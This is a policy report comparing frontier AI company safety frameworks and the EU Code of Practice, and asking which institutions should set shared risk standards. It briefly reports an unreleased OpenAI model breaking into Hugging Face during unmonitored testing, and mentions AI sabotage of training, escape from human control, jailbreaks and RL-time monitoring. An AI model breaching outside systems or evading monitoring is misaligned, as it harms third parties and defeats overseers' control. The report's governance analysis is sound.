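# Which institutions should adopt shared risk standards for frontier AI

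## What a shared risk standard is and what it means to adopt one

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, build these models, and people use them for programming, laboratory science and much else. The same abilities could help someone break into a power company's network or make a biological weapon. Many developers have therefore published safety frameworks, which are rules they set for themselves on how to test their models for severe risks and which safeguards to apply based on the results. A shared standard is a single set of definitions, tests or duties that several developers or governments agree to use, either in place of some of the companies' own rules or in addition to them.

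### How a company safety framework works

A developer begins by naming a risk. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, compared twelve frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The three risks that appear most often in them are help with biological weapons, help with cyber-attacks, and the automation of AI research, which could make the other dangers arrive sooner.

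The developer then sets a capability threshold, a stated level of dangerous ability at which it must strengthen its safeguards. For biological weapons, the threshold might be the ability to give real help to someone with only basic scientific training.

Next, staff or outside evaluators give the model tasks that bear on the risk and try to draw out everything it can do, since a half-hearted test makes a model look safer than it is. If the model reaches the threshold, the developer applies the safeguards that go with it. Some protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the finished model, from theft. Others, such as filters and limits on access, keep users away from the dangerous ability. If the safeguards fall short, the developer holds the model back. ABC Color's *EE.UU. acuerda con Google, Microsoft y xAI revisar sus modelos de IA* (2026) reports, for example, that Anthropic kept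 its Mythos model from the public because of its skill at finding critical software flaws, and offered it only to a group of American companies.

In December 2025, METR found deployment safeguards in all twelve frameworks, but capability thresholds in only nine and conditions for halting development in eight.

METR proposed the idea in 2023, and the first company tried it in September of that year. It spread through the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, where sixteen companies, including Amazon, OpenAI, Naver and Zhipu.ai, signed voluntary pledges, reproduced in the AGORA policy archive as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in France. Each would set thresholds at which a severe risk became intolerable, with input from "trusted actors" such as its home government, and would not develop or deploy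 a model if no measures could keep the risk below those thresholds. Four more companies joined later. Also at Seoul, 27 countries agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The companies did not have to wait for the governments' thresholds, and each set its own.

*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve companies and found many commitments too vague for an outsider to tell whether the company had kept them. A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every point would have scored 54%, three times the median. Much of the shortfall therefore came from companies not adopting practices that their peers already followed, which a common standard can correct. The remaining 46% would require practices that no company had.

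### What a standard can fix

People who call for "a standard" may want agreement on any of four things: vocabulary, test methods, thresholds or management process.

The vocabulary of a shared standard determines who falls under its rules. The Seoul signatories defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that match or exceed the most advanced ones. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) also applies the term to leading models in specialised fields, and to the agents and robots that people build on top of them. A narrow model for designing proteins could count as frontier AI under this wider definition but not under the Seoul one.

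Test methods matter because two developers can both report that they "tested for cyber-attack capability" after doing very different things. One may have set multiple-choice questions about software flaws, while the other may have given the model hacking tools and two days inside a copy of a company network. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) points out that even small changes in the wording of the same questions can shift a model's score considerably. A shared method would fix the tasks, tools, time allowed and scoring. Work on shared methods has begun, but its scope is modest. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document from an international network of government testing bodies, covers automated tests, both multiple-choice and open-ended, but not how evaluators should build their own tests.

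A threshold sets the result that triggers a consequence, and there are two kinds. Thresholds of computing power only pick out the models that deserve a closer look. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. The treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed would begin regulating at points from 10<sup>21</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup>, a ten-thousandfold range. Capability thresholds, the kind in company frameworks, concern what a model can do. They are harder to agree on because a test score is weak evidence of danger. Scholefield and colleagues cite a researcher, Righetti, for the point that a model that fails a test of dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous, since it may answer biology questions well without being able to guide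 a novice through making a weapon.

A standard for management process governs how a company manages risk, including who makes decisions, how often the company repeats tests, what records it keeps and who reviews them. Older industries have such standards. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) cites ISO 26262, which car makers use, and 1992 British regulations that require offshore energy operators to produce a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that an installation is safe enough. It finds that frontier AI lacks relevant standards. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) compares the AI companies' frameworks with general international standards for risk management, so that each can borrow from the other. Process standards remain usable as models and tests change because they don't name any particular model or test. However, two companies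 can follow the same standard faithfully and still reach opposite decisions about the same model.

A shared standard can prescribe how companies set risk thresholds without setting the thresholds itself. Under the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary code for general-purpose AI published in July 2025, signatories must divide each risk into measurable tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. Each company decides where its tiers lie.

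### Five ways to adopt one

In this report, adopting a standard means doing any of five things that give it effect: writing it, testing against it, committing to it, certifying compliance with it, or making it law. A standard might require, for example, that someone test whether a model can carry out cyber-attacks before the developer releases it.

To write that down as a standard, experts have to decide which attacks count, what the practice network looks like, which tools the model gets and how to report the result. NIST, the US standards agency, convenes a consortium that does some of this drafting. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members*, one of the consortium's task groups is to produce "zero drafts", early texts that it then hands to the private-sector bodies that write formal standards. Nobody has to follow the finished standard yet.

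Testing against the standard means running the cyber test on a real, unreleased model. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the US government's testing centre examine their models in this way. Drafters often also learn from such tests that their text does not work, for example because the practice network is too easy. A bad result has no automatic consequence, and the developer decides what to do about the findings.

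When a developer commits, it publicly promises to run the cyber test before every release. The Seoul pledges are an example, and they also show the weakness of this type of commitment, since the signatories reserved the right to change their approach as long as they explained the change publicly.

In certification, an outside body checks a system and vouches for the result. This takes two institutions, one to do the checking and another to decide who is qualified to check. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, describe SB 813, a Californian law of September 2026 that gives the second job to a state agency. The agency will recognise qualified verifiers, although no developer has to hire one. They also argue that any finding should cover only a specific version of a system in a specific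 use, so that an updated model needs a new check. The British government's testing institute has warned that evaluations cannot currently "act as a 'certification' function", meaning that they cannot give confident assurance that a system is safe. A certificate could still confirm the narrower claim that the developer ran the agreed cyber test on a particular version and obtained the stated scores.

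If the requirement is law, a developer who skips the test faces a penalty. Legislators can write the test into the statute, where it quickly becomes outdated, refer to a standard that others maintain, or leave the content to each company. California's SB 53 takes the last approach. It requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and comply with its own framework, which must describe how the developer sets and assesses its thresholds. A law of this type makes a company's cyber test binding but doesn't require companies to use the same test.

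### The institutions

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act. It has a legal mandate to evaluate them, as the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar* (2024) noted, whereas the British and American governments began with companies' voluntary promises of access.

Britain's testing body is the UK AI Security Institute (the UK institute), which was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025.

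Its American counterpart, which sits within NIST, has had three names. It was first called the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a change that the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* presented as "pro-innovation". In late September 2026 an executive order told federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", as TechRadar's *'Yes, we will make that change'* reported, and the body is now NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Here, "the US centre" refers to the body under any of these names.

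These institutes and their counterparts elsewhere belong to a network that first met in San Francisco in November 2024. The network was then called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and NIST now lists it as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science.

Older organisations write formal standards. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish standards for worldwide use. The European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the European Commission's request, and the EU cites them in its Official Journal. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) expected the government institutes to contribute their work to bodies like these, bringing specialist knowledge and some urgency.

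Several leading developers founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, in 2023, and three developers are planning a standards authority as well. A self-regulatory organisation is a body that firms run and fund to set and enforce rules on themselves. Government regulators oversee some of these organisations.

### Six questions to put to each candidate

*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, January 2025) proposes nine criteria for choosing who should build a given test, including expertise, access to models, urgency and the incentive to prevent the harm. Adopting a standard can involve more than building tests, so legal authority and geographic reach need to be added to these four. The resulting six questions vary in importance with the form of adoption. Legal authority, for example, matters little for a body that drafts a cyber test but is essential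 for one that must stop a release.

*Legal authority.* Can the body oblige a developer to do anything, and what happens if the developer refuses?

*Technical skill* is the ability of an institution's staff to design and run tests that reveal what a model can really do. The knowledge this requires is rare for some risks and secret for a few. Thurnherr and colleagues caution against overstating the secrecy, since much of the work on biological risk needs no security clearance.

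A body's access to models should be judged by whether it sees them before release, whether it has enough time with them, and what terms apply. Kalkar and colleagues report that some developers limited what outside evaluators could see and gave them very little time. Written terms lasting several years would be more secure than access by invitation, and *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) makes such terms a condition for any joint testing programme.

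An institution's independence depends on who pays it and whether it can publish findings that the developer dislikes. A company that tests its own model has a conflict of interest, and an outside tester that relies on repeat business from the same few companies has a milder one.

It matters how quickly a body can write a rule and then change it. Some researchers want computing thresholds revised every couple of months. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues that standards for advanced AI should ideally go through ISO, but calls such processes "sluggish" compared with the pace of the technology.

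A body's *geographic reach* depends on how many countries accept its authority and whether those include the countries where developers work. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (Fort, 2024) outlines three possible groups for setting standards: the governments that signed a declaration at Seoul, a group built around the United States and China, and the whole world. Widening the group brings in governments with fewer resources for testing. Most of the 24 countries that the World Internet Conference assessed were fairly well prepared in institutions and organisation, but weaker in technical evaluation and in checking compliance.

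## Where the companies' own safety frameworks differ

Any institution that adopts a shared standard will start from the frameworks that developers already use, and those keep changing. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July 2026. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which is in its second version. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative examined the 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's and Meta's frameworks.

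| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind and Meta, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Known chemical and biological weapons; novel ones; sabotage by AI systems; automated research | Biological and chemical harm; cyber-attack; AI that improves itself | Google DeepMind: a fixed list of severe risks. Meta: also looks for new risks with outside experts |
| Wording of thresholds | What a model would enable a particular group of people, or the model itself, to do | "High" capability widens existing routes to severe harm; "Critical" capability opens new ones | Google DeepMind: capabilities. Meta: catastrophic outcomes |
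| When and how the company tests | For a risk report every three to six months, with extra analysis of markedly more capable models | Early enough to have safeguards ready before release (High) or during development (Critical) | Google DeepMind: gives the model extra tools, as later products might. Meta: picks its tests by looking at comparable models |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer; sometimes the board and a trust as well | A Safety Advisory Group manages the risk and a board committee oversees it | Google DeepMind: an AGI Safety Council has responsibility |
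| What happens if safeguards are missing | The company must delay only in certain competitive situations | No release at High and no unprotected development at Critical, with possible exceptions if a rival has released a similar model | Meta: stops development or withholds the model |

### Which risks count

Two of Anthropic's four thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons. A third covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that could sabotage their work, for instance by tampering with the training of later systems. The fourth covers AI that could automate research, especially AI research. Anthropic has no threshold for cyber-attacks, one of the three risks that METR found most often. The company does act on this danger, as when it held back Mythos, but nothing in its current table of thresholds would require such a decision.

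OpenAI, by contrast, tracks cyber capability as one of its three main categories. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model it had not yet released. After more tests, it confirmed the designation on 1 September in *Path to Astra*, the first time it had put any model at that level. The designation means that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. At this level, OpenAI's rules require safeguards during development as well as before release. Anthropic has no cyber threshold that the same test results would cross.

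A common cyber threshold would close that gap, but it would give no protection while a company underestimates its model, because the company's duties would begin only once it recognised a dangerous ability. OpenAI has already had this problem. During testing, one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model at the time. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

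OpenAI has since required monitoring during reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for all models at least as capable as its Sol model. The monitoring software checks every token, a small piece of text that a model processes, and should raise an alert within 30 minutes. Monitoring adds about 20% to the computing required. Rivals without such a rule can use that computing power to make their models more capable, so OpenAI has a commercial reason to want the rule in a shared standard.

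OpenAI dropped manipulation from one published list of risks and later included it in another. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would no longer handle manipulation through its Preparedness Framework and would instead rely on its terms of service, such as restrictions on using its models in political campaigns, and on monitoring for violations after release. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how its practices fit California's frontier AI law and the EU's Code of Practice. It has headings for harmful manipulation and loss of control. The Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of OpenAI's practice, so the new headings may change little inside the company. Still, legal requirements seem to have brought OpenAI's published list of risks closer to a common one.

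### One finding, two sets of duties

Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks match most closely on chemical and biological weapons, so this area is a good test of whether anyone could translate one framework into the other.

Anthropic has one threshold, CB-1, for chemical and biological weapons that already exist and another, CB-2, for new ones. A model crosses CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain such a weapon and use it with serious potential for catastrophe.

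A model crosses Anthropic's CB-2 threshold if it can take the place of a world-leading specialist on a team developing a new chemical or biological weapon, and if that weapon could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from the best universities that wants to carry the work from design to release. Without AI, the team would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred such specialists.

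OpenAI applies the same two general definitions in every category. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines High capability as one that could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm" and Critical capability as one that could "introduce unprecedented new pathways to severe harm". Someone matching the two frameworks would therefore pair CB-1 with High, since both concern known dangers, and CB-2 with Critical, since both concern new ones.

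The match does not hold for Mythos 5. In June 2026, Anthropic published a system card, the safety report that comes with a new model, for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors, making them considerably more able to do harm, but that the model had not crossed CB-2. These judgements are compatible because a model can help a capable team a great deal and still be unable to replace a specialist the team lacks.

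Suppose OpenAI's staff made the same finding about one of their own models. They would have to decide whether strong help to a skilled team widens an existing route to harm or opens a new one, and the general definitions allow either answer. If they decided it widens an existing route, the model would be rated High, and OpenAI could finish training it and add the safeguards before release. If they decided it opens a new route, the model would be rated Critical and would need safeguards during training too.

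At Anthropic, the finding would require neither decision, and the company would keep applying its existing protections for CB-1. These include classifiers (programs that detect and block dangerous requests and answers), a short list of trusted users exempt from the classifiers, and a constant search for jailbreaks (prompts that get around the safeguards).

The two companies would have different duties even if they agreed on the label. For a model past CB-2, Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections to more kinds of use, identify the most likely routes to an attack and share them with policymakers. It lists tougher measures separately, as recommendations for the whole industry. These say a developer should make a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers could not reliably get round its safeguards or steal the model's weights. Meeting that standard would probably require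 security at about the fourth level of a scale by RAND, a research organisation. Anthropic states that it cannot promise to follow these recommendations on its own. OpenAI's rule for Critical capability, by contrast, applies to OpenAI itself and takes effect while the model is still in development.

A change of wording can also alter the result within one company. In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons. That wording looks closer to the finding about Mythos 5 than CB-2 does, although a state programme differs from other well-resourced groups. On 26 May 2026, two weeks before the system card, the company revised its threshold for novel weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". Outsiders cannot tell from the verdict whether Mythos 5 would have crossed the older threshold, though the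 new wording may well describe the danger better. Any developer that writes its own thresholds is open to this doubt, even when it revises them for good reasons.

### When the safeguards are not ready

Anthropic used to promise unconditionally not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards. The May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed it to deploy a model that had passed a threshold only with the required safeguards in place. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the unconditional pledge.

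Anthropic explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one careful developer stops while the others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections determine the pace of development, and the careful one can no longer do safety research at the frontier. The company said this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving what it calls a highly capable model. This is a model that could replace Anthropic's entire research and engineering staff at a competitive cost, or one that arrives as automated research is roughly doubling the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every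 competitor with such a model can make that argument about it, Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are at least as good. Neither promise would apply to a model that crossed CB-2 but couldn't automate research.

In notes on the policy's versions, Anthropic (2026) states that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the company has since delayed the first stage of training its next advanced models by six weeks, a decision the company described as independent of any security incident. But a rival or regulator could not have relied on that delay in advance, and the old pledge was meant to make such decisions predictable.

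OpenAI has a similar exception: according to Fortune, it would consider releasing a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. The two frameworks have therefore become more alike on this point, but the rule they are converging on is weaker than Anthropic's old one. Both also require each company to judge its competitors' models and safeguards from outside. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know whether its conditions for a delay apply.

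The strongest argument in the frameworks for a shared standard is that it would let a developer stop without wondering whether its rivals had stopped too. Anthropic and OpenAI now both make a version of this argument. Anthropic writes that its industry-wide recommendations would probably be best carried out by having third parties decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether the case is good enough. In late November 2026, OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the company cited the competitive disadvantage of its own decision in September to pause the training and testing of its most capable models. The problem is real even though both companies have a commercial interest in restraining competitors.

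### How the frameworks compare with ordinary risk management

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative compared the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international standards, mainly ISO 31000 for risk management in general and ISO/IEC 23894 for its application to AI. It chose these five companies because their frameworks were among the most established, and it covered each stage of risk management, from assigning responsibility to treating the risk. The comparison relied on published documents, so the companies may do more in private than it shows. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy.

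Under all five frameworks, companies set thresholds for particular risks, tested their models against them, chose safeguards and decided about release. Most frameworks also provided for review by senior management. Some practices went beyond the general standards. Anthropic and Microsoft, for example, ran quick preliminary tests to decide which models needed a fuller examination. Several companies had channels for reporting serious incidents or arranged testing by outsiders, which the general standards rarely cover.

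The largest gap was that the companies' thresholds were not tied to any measure of risk. Engineers usually treat risk as a combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. Aviation sets a numerical limit, under which a catastrophic failure must occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flying by a single aircraft. AI companies mostly describe a harmful scenario in words and give no likelihood. Nobody can therefore tell whether two thresholds in the same framework represent equal risk, let alone whether one company's top level matches another's. The researchers also found that companies rarely explained why they had chosen a threshold or how they combined the results of several tests into one judgement.

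Anthropic's newer text partly addresses these criticisms by requiring risk reports to assess, for each threat, the risk that remains after safeguards and to explain why the benefits justify it. But the thresholds still depend on words such as "significantly" and "serious potential", which two honest experts could apply differently to the same model.

A standards body also has to know which of these gaps it can close. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reviews the literature on each stage of risk management and lists the unsolved problems. It sorts them into three kinds: scientists have not reached agreement, AI practice clashes with established risk management, or everyone agrees on what to do but companies fail to do it. For each problem, it names who is best placed to work on it, such as developers, regulators or standards bodies. It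 offers no solutions, and it warns that a short list of problems in one area may only mean that researchers do not yet understand the area well enough to identify them.

Their sorting is useful because a written standard can require companies to do what they already know how to do, but it cannot create a scientific consensus. For example, Ziosi and colleagues find that methods for predicting misuse are immature, partly because a model's abilities depend on how people prompt it and which tools they connect to it. They also find that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. A shared standard could require that list now, while better prediction will take years of research.

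### What a translation table could not settle

Many of the differences are only in wording. Some companies write "mitigations" where others write "safeguards". In the ISO vocabulary, "risk evaluation" means comparing a measured risk with the limit an organisation has set, while AI companies use "evaluation" for the test itself. Anthropic has changed the meaning of "AI Safety Level" within one policy. The term first referred to both models and safeguards, then only to safeguards, and now only to protections on the company's existing models. A glossary could resolve these differences in wording.

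Measurement is harder to standardize, but it is still a technical problem. OpenAI wants the industry to base its proposed limits partly on perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. According to InfoCom, Pachocki concedes that these scores are hard to compare across developers and don't capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI published its scores but computed them with internal code, so outsiders cannot check them. Common test texts and public code would make scores much easier to compare and check.

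The companies also disagree about how much risk is acceptable, and better measurement would not end that disagreement. Suppose they all accepted the following invented figures. With only the AI models of 2023, the chance of a catastrophic biological attack in a given year would be 1 in 1,000. Models already in use have raised it to 5 in 1,000, and one more model would raise it to 6 in 1,000. The new model would add only 1 in 1,000 to today's risk, but it would bring the total increase since 2023 to 5 in 1,000. Working from the same figures, one developer might refuse to release the model because the total increase is too high, and another might release it because the model's own addition is small.

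The companies' frameworks measure risk against different baselines. OpenAI refers explicitly to marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to some baseline. Anthropic defines CB-2 by comparison with a world that has only the best models of 2023, so the threshold does not rise as competitors release stronger models. But when Anthropic decides whether to go ahead, it may argue that its models add little to the risk that other developers' systems already pose. If that argument plays a major part in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps to oversee the company, must approve the risk report, and Anthropic must explain publicly how the comparison affected its reasoning.

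The frameworks also differ on how sure a company must be that its safeguards work. OpenAI's safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, while Anthropic recommends a "strong argument" that the risk is low. A critical commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objects that OpenAI's sections on safeguards mostly don't specify how much assurance is required, and that the framework is therefore not much of a commitment. The same objection applies to Anthropic's "strong argument". Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment.

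A drafting committee could define both phrases the same way and still have to choose how much doubt to tolerate. That choice determines how much danger people outside the companies must live with, and expertise in testing models does not entitle anyone to make it for them. It also does not clearly fit any of the three kinds of problem that Ziosi and colleagues list, since it is neither a gap in the science nor a failure to carry out what everyone agrees on. This is a reason for a body with public authority to set the acceptable level of risk, even if engineers write the rest of the standard.

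### The case for keeping some variety

Variety among frameworks is useful while the science is young, because nobody yet knows which tests best predict real danger, and separate frameworks let several companies try different answers at once. Anthropic's change log is good evidence of how much a company can learn this way. In October 2024 the company moved from testing its models every three months to every six, because it found that the faster pace made staff repeat tests when they should have been improving them. It also stopped specifying its tests in advance, because the most accurate ones changed too often. It later dropped fixed lists of controls for future models, which it considered too rigid. It has revised its threshold for automated AI research several times, most recently in July 2026, and admits that the threshold is difficult to apply.

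If a standards body had made Anthropic's 2023 text binding on the whole industry, every developer would have inherited these faults and had to wait for the body to correct them. A single standard could also lead every developer to overlook the same risks. If they all relied on one cyber test and it missed a dangerous skill, none of them would catch it.

Companies can also converge without a standard. Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguard if it can do so at a similar cost. By 2026 it had built its industry-wide recommendations around arguments for safety. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documents before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run, and described the safety case as the ideal.

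This argument supports variety in tests and safeguards more than it supports variety in definitions and reporting. Developers can learn from one another's methods only if they can compare results, which private code and heavily redacted reports prevent. Common definitions and a common reporting format would make the experiments more useful, and a standards body could write both now without deciding which test is best.

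When safety frameworks differ, companies can learn from a bad test in one of them with little harm done. This argument doesn't justify letting each developer keep its own rule for releasing a model without adequate safeguards. A premature release could kill people who never used the model, and the customers of more careful developers would be as exposed as anyone else.

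## How the EU AI Office applies and enforces the Code of Practice

Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers, the companies that develop AI models and put them on the EU market, to assess the most capable models for severe risks. The Code of Practice sets out one way to do this. The AI Office, acting for the European Commission, checks whether providers comply with the Act, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine those that don't.

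### From the Act to the Code

Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning a risk that comes from the most capable models and could spread widely enough to harm public health, safety or society as a whole. These providers must evaluate their models with standardised, up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, including risks that arise from a model's development. They must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, and they must adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyber-attack.

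These duties don't specify which tests to run or how much risk is too much. The Act relies on harmonised standards for that detail. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* estimates that those will take three years or more, but the duties took effect after one year. Article 56 therefore provides for a code of practice that companies can follow in the meantime. The Code was published on 10 July 2025, and the European Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, have confirmed that it is adequate for showing compliance.

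A provider can show that it meets its duties by following the Code, by following a harmonised standard once one exists, or by "alternative adequate means". Following a harmonised standard brings a presumption of conformity. If the Commission thought a provider's cyber tests were too easy, but the provider had taken them from the standard, the Commission would have to show that the provider had still broken the law. Signing the Code brings no such presumption. A signatory may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance, but the Commission can still conclude that it has not demonstrated it.

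*How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026) describes signing the Code as a way to create a presumption of compliance, but Article 55 attaches that presumption to harmonised standards, not to codes. The practical difference may be small for now, because the European Commission has told signatories that its enforcement will focus on whether they keep to the Code. However, the Commission could change this policy without any amendment to the Act.

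### If no standard arrives

The Commission can write its own rules, called common specifications, if the European standards bodies don't produce a suitable standard. Under *Article 41*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, it must first have asked them for one. It can then act if none of them accepts the request, if they miss the deadline, or if their standard neglects fundamental rights or doesn't match the request. There must also be no suitable standard in the EU's Official Journal, and none expected there within a reasonable period. The Commission must consult the Act's advisory forum, and a committee of member-state representatives votes on the text.

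A provider that followed the common specifications would get the same presumption of conformity as one that followed a standard. Any other provider would have to show that its own solution was at least equivalent to the specifications. This would be a considerable change for companies outside the Code, which now need only show that their means are adequate. The Commission would have to repeal the specifications once the Official Journal listed a standard covering the same duties.

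*Recital 117*, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in its guide to the Act, provided a second fallback through implementing acts. These are detailed rules that the Commission adopts under an existing law. The Commission could use one to approve a code of practice and give it "general validity" across the Union. It could also use one to set common rules of its own if nobody finished a code in time or the AI Office found the code inadequate. General validity would have raised the Code's official standing, but the recital does not make signing compulsory.

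Late standards have already disrupted another part of the Act. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Omnibus, cites the delay in preparing standards as one reason compliance was more burdensome than expected for providers of high-risk AI systems, which have their own rules. Lawmakers postponed those rules to December 2027 and August 2028. They left the duties for general-purpose models in force, as the law firm Steptoe notes. If the standards for frontier models are also late, providers will still have these duties, and the Code will probably remain their main guide.

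### A model's path through the Safety and Security chapter

The Code also has chapters on transparency and copyright, but only the Safety and Security chapter resembles a company safety framework. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) goes through its requirements measure by measure. A hypothetical provider with a new model would meet them in roughly the following order.

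A company must first confirm its framework for managing risk, within four weeks of notifying the Commission that its model is powerful enough to fall under the rules and at least two weeks before launch. The framework explains when the company will run quick tests, how it divides each risk into tiers, which safeguards apply to each tier, and how advice from outsiders, including governments, affects its decisions. The company gives the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming the framework. It must review the framework at least once a year, and sooner after a serious incident or a near miss.

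Next, the company identifies the risks, including those the Code prescribes and others it has to look for itself. The Brussels Times, citing a Commission statement, reported that providers must address harms including disasters involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear material, cyber-attacks, AI that escapes human control, harmful manipulation of people, and damage to fundamental rights. The prescribed list corrects one of the differences between company frameworks, because a signatory cannot leave cyber-attacks out of its assessment the way Anthropic leaves them out of its table of thresholds. For each risk, the company writes scenarios describing how the harm could occur.

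The company then analyses each risk by testing the model, studying past incidents and consulting experts, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The Oxford Martin researchers found that companies' thresholds were not linked to likelihood and severity. The Code calls for this link but lets the company express the estimate in numbers, rough scores or words.

The result determines the model's tier. Suppose the company starts its second tier for cyber-attacks at success on 30 out of 100 tasks in a practice network, and the new model succeeds on 24. The Code requires a safety margin, because tests can miss abilities and users can get round safeguards. If the company has set a margin of 10 tasks, it must put any model that scores 20 or more in the second tier, including this one. Another signatory might start its second tier at 60 tasks, use the same margin, and put the same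 model in its first tier, and both companies would be following the Code.

Under the Code, a company may continue developing a model, release it or use it only if it judges the risks acceptable, both individually and together, under the criteria in its own framework. If the overall risk is too high, the company must restrict or withdraw the model or strengthen its safeguards, and then assess the model again. On paper, this rule is stricter than the current frameworks of Anthropic and OpenAI, which make some allowance for what competitors do. But each company writes its own criteria and might try to include the same allowance in them.

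Safeguards can include filters, training the model to refuse dangerous requests, releasing it in stages and monitoring it continuously. The company must also protect the model from theft until it publishes the weights or retires the model. Before release, it sends the AI Office a Model Report covering the risks it found, its analysis, its safeguards, the model's behaviour and any outside evaluations. It doesn't have to wait for the AI Office to agree before releasing the model.

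After release, the company watches how people use the model. It must give enough independent evaluators free access to its most advanced versions, including some with few safeguards, unless a comparably safe model is available. It may not sue evaluators who test and publish in good faith, and its disclosure policy must normally let them publish within 30 business days. The deadline for reporting a serious incident depends on the severity of the harm. It is two days for an incident affecting critical infrastructure, such as a power grid.

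### How the AI Office adds detail

The framework must also include a forecast of when the company's models will pass the highest tier they have reached so far. The company explains its assumptions and can draw on forecasting methods, expert surveys or its own estimates. Together, these forecasts could warn the AI Office months ahead that several companies expect a dangerous ability, but at the moment they would be hard to combine. In the example above, one signatory has already reached its second tier, while the other might forecast reaching its second tier in 2028, although both have the same model.

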